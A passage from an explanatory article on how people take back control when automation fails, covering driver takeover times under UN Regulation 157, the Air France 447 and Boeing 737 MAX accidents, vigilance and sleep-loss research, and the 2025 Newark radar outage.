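An average takeover time of three seconds could come from a group in which nearly everyone takes three seconds, or from one in which most people take two and a few take twenty. The second group will have more accidents if the car allows only five seconds. Eriksson and Stanton criticise designers for relying on the mean or median, and argue that a handover should suit the range of people who will use it, as a seat's dimensions do.

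Slow responses also matter more as the number of cars grows. If a million cars each hand over once a day, an event that occurs in one of every 100,000 handovers will happen ten times a day. An experiment with 26 drivers and a few hundred handovers can't measure anything so rare. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own analysis, which they consider unsuitable for estimating crash risk or setting a safe amount of notice. They did find that response times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, with a correlation of 0.82. A phone in the driver's hand is therefore likely to lengthen the slowest responses as well as the average.

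The published averages can also leave out the worst cases. In some experiments, a few drivers never responded before the car reached the obstacle. They had no takeover time to record, so the average covers only the drivers who responded.

### Drivers who know the alert is coming

The participants in all these experiments knew they would have to take over, which makes the measured times too short. The people in the simulator and on the motorway received a request every 30 to 45 seconds, whereas the owner of an automated car might go for weeks without an unexpected one. Drivers in the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and half a second faster when they could anticipate the alert. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove in more than one condition, which usually means they took over repeatedly.

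A simulator can also bias the results in the opposite direction, because nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash and drivers have less reason to hurry. The faster responses on the motorway are consistent with this, but those drivers were also expecting the requests, so that experiment doesn't measure how quickly someone reacts to a surprise alert on a real road. There is no reason to assume that the two biases cancel out, and surprise is probably the bigger problem for the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety.

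There is less evidence about sleepy drivers and long journeys. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness or the length of the automated drive in their analysis because the original papers often did not record them. Only five of their 129 studies used a real car. The delay of 1.19 seconds for closed eyes comes from very few experiments, and people who close their eyes for an experiment are not necessarily asleep. At 70 mph, the Leeds route takes about 47 minutes and the 30-kilometre simulator route about 16. Drives this short are weak evidence of how someone would respond after sitting idle for three hours at night, and a sleeping driver might not respond to the alert at all.

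A car can monitor where the driver is looking, as the one in the Leeds simulator did. About half the drivers there learned to keep their eyes on the road by the third time the automation switched off. That may be a good way to keep a supervising driver attentive, but it defeats the purpose of a system meant to let the driver look away.

### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets international rules for cars that let the driver look away. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without driver input. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments that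 took effect on 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes, according to *UN R157*, a summary by GlobalAutoRegs.

A handover starts with a transition demand, the car's request that the driver take over. The reason may be planned, such as the motorway exit on the route, or unplanned, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a truck. The car must manage the wipers, lights and demister so that the driver can see. It must also immediately switch off anything on its own screens that is unrelated to driving, but this rule doesn't cover phones. The driver may still be holding one, and the experiments suggest that this adds more than a second to the response.

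If the driver doesn't take over, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic procedure for reducing the danger to its occupants and other traffic. The commonly quoted minimum wait is ten seconds from the start of the demand, but a severe failure of the car or its automation can trigger the manoeuvre sooner. The car may then try to stop, for example on the hard shoulder, in the slowest lane or in its current lane. Some cars can change lanes to reach a better place, but a car that can't may end up stationary in a live motorway lane.

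The car may therefore start to stop itself after ten seconds, so a driver who takes longer to respond won't necessarily crash. The regulation also requires the active system to brake hard or swerve, without waiting for the driver, if a collision is imminent and gentle braking won't prevent it. The experiments that give drivers a few seconds to avoid a stationary vehicle are more relevant to Level 2 cars, where the driver is responsible for anything the system misses.

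Most drivers in the experiments would have met a ten-second limit. The median driver took over in 3.08 seconds on the motorway and 6.06 seconds when reading in the simulator. According to one earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. According to another, ten seconds seems adequate, but the driver's condition and the situation also matter.

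The spread of the simulator times gives a rough idea of how many drivers would miss the limit. Response times usually follow a skewed curve, with a long tail of slow responses. If they follow a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the time has a normal distribution, the share of responses slower than ten seconds is

P(time > 10 s) = 1 − Φ(ln(10 / m) / σ)

where m is the median, σ is the spread of the logarithms and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For drivers who were reading, m was 6.06 seconds, and the middle half of the times spanned 2.39 seconds, which gives σ ≈ 0.29. About 4 percent would then take longer than ten seconds. A commuter who took over twice a day would miss the limit about once every 12 working days.

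For drivers who were watching, the same calculation gives about one response in 700. But it also puts the chance of a response as slow as 25.75 seconds below one in a billion, and one occurred among a few hundred responses. The curve evidently underestimates how often very long delays occur. However, the participants had no deadline, and many would presumably have responded sooner if they had known that the car was about to stop. Neither figure can replace a test that uses the regulation's own warnings on drivers who are not expecting them.

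Drivers need much longer than ten seconds to regain stable control. In the Leeds experiment, they had barely begun correcting the steering by then. A driver who responds to the demand after eight seconds may meet the ten-second limit but still drive unsteadily for another half a minute with the automation off. At 130 km/h, the car covers 360 metres in ten seconds and 1.4 kilometres in 40.

A car can give the driver more notice when a handover is predictable. If the route is set, it could alert the driver a minute before the exit, or about 2.2 kilometres ahead at 130 km/h. Maps and traffic services can provide similar warning of many roadworks. A load falling from a truck allows no such warning, so the car must either handle the situation until the driver is ready or stop safely without them.

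### Which cars still rely on a driver who looks away

Few carmakers still offer Level 3 systems. S&P Global reported that BMW and Stellantis are already retreating from Level 3 and that Mercedes-Benz is likely to withdraw, so it is uncertain whether buyers can still order the S-Class or EQS with the system in late 2026. Removing the option from new cars doesn't necessarily disable it in cars people already own.

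The takeover problem remains as advanced Level 2 systems replace these models. Drivers using Level 2 systems should respond faster because they are supposed to be watching the road. But the system may fail without warning, and the driver then has only as much time as the traffic ahead allows. Cars that need no human fallback avoid the handover.

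## What happens when an autopilot hands the aircraft back to the pilots?

A pilot whose autopilot disconnects in cruise is better placed than a driver whose car hands back control on a motorway, because airline pilots train for failures, a second pilot shares the work, and there is rarely anything nearby to hit. Pilots usually take the controls within seconds and fly on safely. On Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, one of the pilots also took the controls as soon as the autopilot disconnected, but within a minute the aircraft was stalling. The crew never recovered from the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

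### Air France flight 447

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. According to BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the captain went to rest at about 02:02, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit, the one in the right seat flying and the one in the left seat monitoring. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, tubes that face into the airflow and measure the pressure used to calculate airspeed. The airspeed readings began to disagree, and the autopilot disconnected. The autothrust disconnected a few seconds later.

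The loss of airspeed data also changed how the aircraft responded to its pilots. On an A330, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. Under normal law, the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls, losing lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. Flight 447 switched to a reserve law without this protection. The sidestick now controlled roll directly, so the pilot had to correct any tendency to bank. The computers still controlled pitch, holding the aircraft close to level flight with very little input from the pilot.

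| Time since disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One co-pilot takes the controls. A gust rolls the aircraft to the right. |
| 5 s | The stall warning sounds briefly after he raises the nose. |
| 11 s | The monitoring pilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 31 s | The left airspeed display is correct again, at 223 knots, about 50 knots slower than before. |
| 44 s | The roll is under control, and the nose is about 6 degrees up. |
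| 46 s | The stall warning starts again and lasts 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full thrust and raises the nose. |
| About 1 min | All three airspeed displays agree. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The aircraft gained height at the expense of speed. If thrust exactly balances drag, an aircraft that starts at speed v and climbs a height h slows to

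v′ = √(v² − 2gh)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 240 m/s, roughly the cruising speed of flight 447, a climb of 3,000 feet (914 metres) leaves about 199 m/s, a loss of one sixth. Flight 447 had even less to spare, because its thrust was initially too low for level flight and drag increased as the angle of attack grew.

The original fault left the crew without airspeed data for only about a minute. The left display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54, and the right display for at most 61. By the end of that minute, the crew also had to deal with a stall.

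BEA also simulated what would have happened if the pilot had left the sidestick alone. The aircraft would gradually have rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. In pitch, making no input would have been safer than the inputs the pilot made.

### Flying, diagnosis and teamwork

The first problem was how the pilot flew the aircraft by hand. The gust banked it by 8.4 degrees in two seconds, and he moved the sidestick almost from one stop to the other, which kept the aircraft rocking. He also raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The investigators call these inputs abrupt and excessive for high altitude.

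The investigators can explain the pilot's first pull on the stick fairly easily. The blocked probes made his altimeter read about 300 feet too low, so he may have been trying to return to his assigned level. It is harder to explain why he kept pulling. The investigators suggest he may have been absorbed in controlling the roll, or carrying out a climb he had wanted to make before the failure. They largely rule out an awkward seating position as the cause.

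The flight director's steering bars, which disappeared and returned several times, may also have misled him. At one point they indicated a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, and later one of 1,400. BEA thinks he probably followed them while the stall warning was sounding.

The crew also failed to diagnose the problem, although both pilots noticed within about ten seconds that something was wrong with the airspeed. Neither called for the relevant procedure, which was to switch off the remaining automatic systems and set a known pitch and thrust. Those settings keep an aircraft at a safe speed even if nobody can read the speed. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the message screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and flight protections. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum. Later in the flight, the pilot flying said he had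 the impression that they were going fast, and he reduced the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may have feared flying too fast when the aircraft was stalling.

Neither pilot mentioned the stall warning during the 54 seconds it sounded. It then became misleading. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot seems to have responded by pulling the nose back up.

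Teamwork broke down too. The captain had implied that the co-pilot in the right seat, who had 2,936 flying hours, would be in charge, but he didn't say so in front of both co-pilots. The other co-pilot, who had 6,547 hours and a management job at the airline, took the lead after the autopilot disconnected, and neither of them acknowledged the change. Neither said what he was trying to achieve, and on an A330 one pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with the sidestick.

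The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told the pilot flying to descend. The BEA considers this instruction imprecise but good enough for the short term. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The monitoring pilot then went back to looking for the fault and switched the right display to another source of data. The original source was about to recover, so the pilot flying saw a false airspeed for longer than he would have without the switch.

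These failures made each other worse. The monitoring pilot could not study the fault and watch the flight path at the same time, and the pilot flying may have had little attention left to work out what was wrong. Hand-flying mattered most in the first 46 seconds, because a steady aircraft would have given the crew time to understand the problem. After that, the crew had to recognise the stall before they could recover from it.

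### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a loud alarm. The muscles tense, the heart speeds up, and the immediate reaction passes within seconds. Surprise occurs when events contradict a person's understanding of a situation, and it can last until they find a new explanation. Either can happen without the other, as when a loud alarm startles a pilot during a planned drill, or when an instrument surprises them by quietly drifting to an impossible reading.

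The BEA often uses "startle effect" for both mechanisms, but they may explain different parts of the accident. A sharp pull on the stick just after an alarm is consistent with startle. Startle alone is a poor explanation for still holding the nose up a minute later, when the pilots were trying to make sense of conflicting information. The investigators inferred the pilots' states of mind from voices and control inputs, so they could not measure how much each mechanism contributed.

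In their account of surprise, people act on their mental picture of a situation. A pilot who has practised a response often enough can perform it automatically. When a problem is less familiar, the pilot has to identify it and recall the right rule. If no rule seems to fit, the pilot has to discard the old picture and form a new one, which is slow and takes a great deal of attention. The flight 447 crew had to do this in a very noisy cockpit. In the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the long stall warning starting, another alert sounded for 34 seconds.

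All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, and the pilot flying had done so four months earlier. But they knew the scenario in advance, and it did not include the stream of messages that appeared on flight 447. The co-pilots had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before a stall is larger than in cruise. In that training, they expected the stall warning and had prepared their response. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

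The accident is good evidence that completing a familiar exercise does not prove a crew can handle the same fault when it occurs unexpectedly. It is not a controlled test of how much surprise alone affects performance, because the altitude, turbulence and number of alarms also differed from the simulator exercise.

Rules on recent practice did not cover the gap either. The pilot flying had made seven landings in the preceding three months, more than twice the number the American rule requires. His colleague had flown the outward leg to keep his qualification up to date.

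BEA therefore recommended that EASA require regular hand-flying exercises in approaching and recovering from a stall, including at high altitude. It also wanted instructors to build surprise into training scenarios. Surprise exercises can teach pilots to manage confusion, but they may do little to suppress the startle reflex. A simple and safe first action, such as holding a known pitch, helps with both startle and surprise because the pilot can take it before understanding the fault.

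### Crews who lost their airspeed and landed safely

Accident reports give a biased picture of handovers because investigators rarely write about uneventful flights. BEA partly corrected for this by studying 13 other flights on which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all 13, and on at least 12 the control law changed for the rest of the flight. Every aircraft stayed within its safe limits, and every crew got the autopilot and autothrust back. Apart from five deliberate descents, the aircraft's altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet.

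These crews did not necessarily diagnose the fault better. Four of them failed to identify it as unreliable airspeed, and the investigators found no sign that any crew applied the procedure. The pilots generally gave priority to flying the aircraft, and either held a cruise attitude or descended. The faults were also short. The longest continuous loss of valid airspeed lasted three minutes and 20 seconds, so a crew that made only small inputs could wait for the readings to return.

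The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights, and a distinct movement of the controls caused it on only one. On the others, turbulence briefly raised the angle of attack in an aircraft that had lost its normal protections. Pilots who reported such events often thought the warning didn't match what was happening. It was therefore not unusual for the crew of flight 447 to ignore the first brief warning, but ignoring the long one was far more serious.

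Another crew came closer to losing control. On a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, at least two of an A330's probes iced up at 36,000 feet. Both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard. The forces on board ranged from almost twice normal gravity to slightly below zero, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The first reaction was as rough as on flight 447, but the pilots' response to the stall warning seems to have kept them from losing control.

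Thirteen safe flights are too few to establish that such failures are nearly always survivable. If each crew independently had a 20 percent chance of losing control, the probability that all 13 would cope is 0.8¹³, or about 5.5 percent. The record makes a failure rate much above one in five unlikely, but it is consistent with both one in ten and one in a thousand. Adding flight 447 would give one accident in 14, which is probably too high an estimate, because the accident was the reason for collecting the other cases.

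The 13 flights may also not be typical. BEA left out the TAM flight because there was no crew report, and it notes that pilots' reports do not always show how serious an event was. Crews may not have reported the mildest cases.

Losing the airspeed along with the autopilot is also much harder than losing the autopilot alone. In a simple disconnection, the instruments and the normal control law still work, so crews should cope more often than in this sample. Consistent with this, European rules let some commercial aircraft fly for several days without a working autopilot. To calculate the number of accidents per disconnection, an airline would have to count every disconnection, including the many that pilots correct without writing a report.

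### Quick reactions and the Boeing 737 MAX

To certify an aircraft, a manufacturer assesses how dangerous each possible failure would be. The danger often depends on what the pilots do next, so the manufacturer has to assume how they will respond. BEA reports, for example, that the expected reaction time to a stall warning is a few seconds.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined similar assumptions behind the Boeing 737 MAX. US guidance stated that pilots would take "immediate action" to relieve unusual forces on the controls, so designers could assume that those forces would not last long. The guidance did not define "immediate" in seconds, which left no figure to compare with a real crew's response time.

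The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted, and a high angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor could trigger it. The crews in these accidents were therefore already flying by hand when the automation intervened.

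Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would readily notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the control column becoming heavier. It also assumed that they would then correct the trim and, if the stabiliser kept moving, follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, which includes switching off the electric trim motor.

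Boeing tested the classification with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement, so the pilots had a single clear problem to assess, without the other warnings that such a fault produces.

The crews who encountered the fault in service had several problems at once. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker warned the captain of a stall, the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain turned off the electric trim, turned it back on, and turned it off again when the problem returned. The crew worked through three checklists and completed the flight by trimming the aircraft by hand.

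The next crew to fly that aircraft, on 29 October, had the same fault on Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew corrected it each time until the last few, when their corrections were not enough. All 189 people on board died.

On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right. MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, moved the stabiliser to push the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain began to correct it about three seconds later. After MCAS moved the stabiliser a second time, the crew turned off the electric trim, as the procedure requires. But the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before the crash, the electric trim appears to have been on again. MCAS moved the stabiliser once more,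 and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

The Ethiopian captain corrected the trim about 12 seconds after the movement began, and the Lion Air crew corrected it repeatedly, so slow first reactions do not explain these accidents. MCAS stopped each time a pilot used the trim switches, then started again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. Boeing had expected crews to recognise a continuous movement, but one that stops when the pilot responds and then returns is probably harder to recognise as a runaway, especially with a stall warning going off.

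This assumption can greatly change the estimated accident rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous failure occurs once in 100,000 flights. If one crew in 100 mishandles it, there is an accident every 10 million flights. If half the crews mishandle it, there is one every 200,000 flights, which is 50 times the accident rate with equally reliable equipment.

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". He added that the board's report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The report relied on preliminary accident reports, so it is stronger evidence about Boeing's tests than about why the crews acted as they did.

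The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume pilots will respond correctly, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop reliable methods for testing such assumptions, and write those methods into its rules. It also wanted aircraft to have diagnostic systems that show pilots which action is most urgent. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found the existing ways of assessing human error unsatisfactory in 2002.

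### What changed after the accidents

Air France replaced the probes on its A330s and A340s within two weeks of the loss of flight 447. That summer it added a simulator session on unreliable airspeed, which included high-altitude flight in alternate control law, the approach to a stall and a landing without airspeed readings. From March 2010, the captain had to name a relief co-pilot, who would sit in the left seat and monitor while the other co-pilot flew. These changes addressed both gaps in hand-flying practice and ambiguity about who was in charge.

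Changes to cockpit warnings were slower. In 2012 the BEA recommended that EASA study a dedicated warning to help crews understand faults like the one on flight 447. According to the NTSB, the recommendation was closed in February 2019 with a response rated "partially adequate". Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed five weeks later, and that September the NTSB called for diagnostic systems to address much the same problem.

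In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive for the 737 MAX, describing the signs of a faulty sensor and instructing pilots to turn off the electric trim and leave it off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian accident happened four months later. By September 2019 Boeing had developed new MCAS software with more layers of protection, but the certification process that had accepted the original assumptions was still in use for new aircraft.

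## How long can people keep up an unaided task?

The crews of Air France flight 447 and Lion Air flight 610 lost control within minutes of the failure, too soon for the extra work to tire them. If the handover happens over an ocean, a crew that gets through it may still have to fly by hand for one to three hours. The limits on how long people can carry on set in at different times. Attention to a quiet display can slip within half an hour, continuous work wears people down over hours, and lost sleep takes effect over a day or more.

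### Watching for something that rarely happens

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. His best-known test used a clock whose hand moved in regular steps and occasionally jumped two at once. People had to report the double steps in sessions that lasted more than two hours, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*.

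In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) describe Mackworth's finding that people detected fewer targets after the first half hour of a watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth reduced or removed it by interrupting the watch with a telephone call, giving people a half-hour break or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive made no difference.

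In a later experiment, people watched the same kind of clock and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As the session went on, they detected fewer double steps and responded to the light more slowly. Both effects were much smaller in another group that had a 30-second interruption every five minutes, which took up about a tenth of the session.

Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets. Many of them use signal detection theory, which assumes that an observer reports a target when the evidence for it passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from a target and from a non-target, in standard deviations. If c is the threshold, measured from the non-target average, then

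share of targets detected = Φ(d′ − c)

share of non-targets reported by mistake = Φ(−c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table starts with d′ = 2 and c = 1, which are illustrative values, and gives three changes that would each cut detections from 84 to 69 percent.

| Change during the watch | Targets detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% |
| Observer demands stronger evidence (c = 1.5) | 69% | 7% |
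| Observer is worse at telling targets from non-targets (d′ = 1.5) | 69% | 16% |
| Observer looks away 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

The remedy depends on why the observer is missing signals. A supervisor can ask an overcautious observer to report doubtful signals too. If sensitivity has fallen, a clearer display may help, while someone who keeps looking away needs a break or something to do. The early experiments conflicted, as Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more cautious, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate note that looking away is hard to distinguish from a combination of greater caution and lower sensitivity, because it reduces both detections and false alarms.

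Half an hour is probably too pessimistic a limit on steering, because flying by hand provides the feedback and frequent events that kept people alert in the laboratory. If the nose drifts up, the altimeter soon shows it, the pilot corrects, and the altimeter shows whether the correction worked. An uncorrected drift also grows until the pilot is likely to notice it, unlike a missed double step of the clock hand, which leaves no trace.

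In other ways it could be too optimistic. Someone watching a clock can daydream for much of the session without missing anything, but a pilot holding altitude in turbulence gets little rest between corrections. Flying by hand also leaves less attention for the fuel gauges and the radio, which the crew must still monitor for rare events, so they might hold altitude well for two hours and miss a fuel leak.

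### Hours of continuous work

Demanding work needs constant attention, and people gradually run out of the spare capacity to recover from a mistake or handle something unexpected. Heavy controls add physical effort. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had to keep pulling on the column because the aircraft was out of trim, and muscles tire sooner when they hold a steady force than when they can rest between efforts.

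Angus and Heslegrave (1985), in *Effects of sleep loss on sustained cognitive performance*, give a rough idea of how long people can do demanding mental work. At a Canadian military research institute, they had 12 female students aged 19 to 24 act as duty officers in a simulated command post for 54 hours. Each worked alone, reading messages about a battle, answering questions, filing summaries and moving pins on a map. In between, a computer tested their reasoning, reaction time and memory. They had breaks of 5 to 20 minutes between work sessions, but no sleep.

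The participants woke at 7 a.m. and started work at 9 a.m. Their performance on a reaction test, which they took every six hours, was stable until 5 a.m. the next day. They began to slow down on a decoding task they already knew well at about 9 p.m., after 12 hours of work. So a rested young person can apparently do demanding mental work for most of a day, given short breaks and some control over the pace. A lone pilot flying by hand has neither, though two pilots can take turns at the controls.

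Participants in the experiment did not steer anything and had not lost any automation. The driving experiments measured people who had just lost it, but only briefly. Drivers in the Leeds simulator had control for a minute before the automation could come back on, and those in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment had control for less than that. None of these studies measured operators' performance for hours after their automation was switched off.

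An airline that wants to know whether its crews can fly by hand for three hours has to either extrapolate from tasks that are not much like flying or test the crews in a simulator. It could disconnect the autopilot without warning in mid-ocean, have the crew fly on to a landing, and record how far the aircraft strayed from its altitude in each half hour, how many radio calls the crew missed and how well they landed. The last half hour would matter most, because the approach comes when the crew is most tired.

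### One night without sleep, and then another

The participants in the command-post experiment performed much worse after the first night. The table gives their scores as a percentage of their starting level, along with results that Angus and Heslegrave quote from earlier studies with less demanding schedules.

| Task | First night | Second night | Earlier studies, first and second nights |
|---|---|---|---|
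| Pressing the right key for one of four symbols | 76% | 43% | 90%, 79% |
| Logical reasoning | 57% | 26% | 71%, 35% |
| Encoding and decoding map references | 72% | 41% | No change, about 50% |
| Detecting short tones | 66% | 38% | 60%, 35% |

Angus and Heslegrave describe performance as generally unacceptable by the second night. They think earlier researchers underestimated the effect by testing people only occasionally, so that people could rest between tests and save their energy for them. One such study, by Wilkinson in 1964, found no visible decline on simple tasks of perception and movement after as long as 60 hours without sleep. But in the command-post experiment, people became much worse even at pressing the right key, so we can't assume that a pilot too tired to diagnose a fault can still steer.

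On self-paced tasks, people slowed down but made few extra mistakes. They could not slow down for the tones, which came every two seconds, so they missed more of them. Pilots can't set their own pace in flight either. Someone who has been awake for two days may still be able to plan a route, given enough time, but be unfit to land in a crosswind.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of lost sleep from those of long hours and the time of day. It had no comparison group that did the same work but slept at night, and people tend to perform worst between about 2 and 6 a.m. in any case. The participants were also students with about a day's training, so experienced officers might have coped better.

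During the first night and the second day, people felt less tired and sleepy just after a short break than in the middle of a work session. By the second night, breaks made little difference.

Sleep is much more effective than short breaks. In *Sleep loss, recovery sleep, and military performance*, Haslam (1982) studied ten experienced infantry soldiers during a nine-day defensive exercise. After 90 hours with almost no sleep, four hours of uninterrupted sleep improved their performance markedly. Twelve hours of sleep spread over about three days raised it from roughly 50 to 88 percent of normal, except in tests at 5.45 a.m. A unit that can spare each soldier for four hours a day can therefore keep going much longer than one that gives everyone frequent short breaks.

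How long a crew can fly without an autopilot depends on when it fails as well as on how long the flight lasts. An airliner diverting across an ocean will land long before its crew misses a second night's sleep. But if the autopilot fails at 4 a.m., after the crew has been awake for a full day, they already have some of the impairment that the students had on their first night.

### Flying an airliner on its engines

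On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10 with 296 people on board, broke apart during cruise. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls (NTSB, 1990). Although this was not an automation failure, the crew still had to do by hand a job that nobody had designed for people.

The DC-10's crew could steer only with the two remaining engines. More thrust on the left engine turned the aircraft to the right, and more thrust on both tended to raise the nose. *DC10, Sioux City USA, 1989*, a summary of the accident and its investigation, describes how an off-duty DC-10 training captain on board helped the crew by working the throttles.

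Without working control surfaces, an aircraft tends to swing slowly up and down, speeding up as it descends and slowing as it climbs. In an idealised case, each swing takes

T ≈ π√2 · v/g

where v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At an illustrative speed of 110 m/s, one swing takes about 50 seconds, so an aircraft could go through some 50 of them in three quarters of an hour. Jet engines also take time to respond. A pilot who adds thrust only once the nose is dropping may make the next climb worse, so whoever works the throttles has to keep anticipating the motion.

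On 19 July 1989, the crew of a DC-10 kept it flying for 44 minutes after an engine failed. The engine failed at 15:16 (Aviation Safety Network, *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10 N1819U, Wednesday 19 July 1989*), and the aircraft crash-landed at Sioux City at 16:00 (FAA, *McDonnell Douglas D-10*). The crash killed 111 people, and 185 survived.

The flight is evidence that a crew can keep up an exhausting, unfamiliar control task for at least 45 minutes if someone else can take over part of it. It is not evidence of how much longer they could have lasted. The crash does not show that their endurance ran out, because the aircraft was barely controllable and a fresh crew might have done no better on the approach. Airlines also cannot plan on having this help, because most flights do not carry a spare training captain.

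### Ninety seconds without radar

On 28 April 2025, controllers in Philadelphia who guide aircraft into and out of Newark Liberty International Airport lost their radar and radios. An FAA official told senators that the main data line had failed and the backup had not taken over (Bloomberg Government, *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage*, 2025). The controllers were handling about 15 to 20 flights at the time, according to a Flightradar24 analysis (AccuWeather, *Inside the multi-day meltdown at Newark airport*).

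The FAA official said the outage lasted 90 seconds. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said it lasted about 30 seconds, according to Mediaite's *‘I Don’t Know Where You Are!’ New Audio Reveals Chaotic Moment*. The two figures may describe different parts of the failure. Kelly (2025) reports in the *New York Times* article *How Lost Radar and Silent Radios Have Upended Newark Air Travel* that one controller lost his radar, while some of his colleagues could still see the aircraft but had no radio for 30 seconds.

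Those colleagues phoned controllers in New York and asked them to keep their aircraft away from Newark's airspace, and then could only wait. A controller who could still talk to one small aircraft told its pilot that the radar had failed and that he should call the tower when he got closer. These measures either kept more aircraft from arriving or passed work to someone who could still do it.

An operator who cannot see or steer the aircraft can keep up the task for almost no time, however rested they are. Kelly describes an outage on 27 August 2024 in which a controller with decades of experience lost his radar for about a minute and a half while handling half a dozen aircraft. He tried to direct them from memory. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers more than six nautical miles in 90 seconds, so what a controller remembers soon goes out of date. By the time the radar picture came back,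 one of the aircraft was well inside LaGuardia's airspace.

No aircraft crashed on 28 April, but at least five FAA employees took 45 days of trauma leave afterwards, according to News-Press NOW. Kelly reports that because of the leave and other staffing problems, 16 certified controllers were available each day for the Newark area, less than half the number normally needed to cover every shift. More than 1,000 flights were delayed or cancelled. One Monday evening at least two weeks later, delays at the airport still averaged more than an hour and a half. An FAA spokesperson blamed a controller shortage that the leave had made worse, according to WHYY's *Air traffic controllers briefly lose radar access again at Newark airport*.

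The FAA then cut the hourly maximum at Newark from 77 take-offs and landings to 56 while a runway was under construction, and to 68 at other times (*Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport, Order Establishing Targeted Scheduling Limits*, 2025). In September 2025, it announced an extension that raised the limit to 72 (FAA, 2025). The limit now runs until 30 October 2027, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief*.

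| | June 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified controllers for the Newark area | 24 | 28 |
| Target | 38 | 46 |
| Share of target | 63% | 61% |
| Hourly flight limit | 56, then 68 | 72 |
| Limit as a share of the earlier 77 | 73%, then 88% | 94% |

The FAA gave construction, staffing and equipment failures as reasons for the original order, so the table doesn't show how much traffic the agency removed for the controllers' sake. Traffic has since recovered much more than staffing has.

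### Doing less, and sharing the work

These cases suggest that people can keep a task going for a long time if someone reduces the workload, if crews take turns and if everyone accepts a lower output. The first part is partly arithmetic. Suppose each aircraft takes s seconds of a controller's attention and a new one arrives every a seconds. If n controllers can share the work equally and each works at a fraction p of normal speed, they keep up as long as

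s / (n × p) ≤ a

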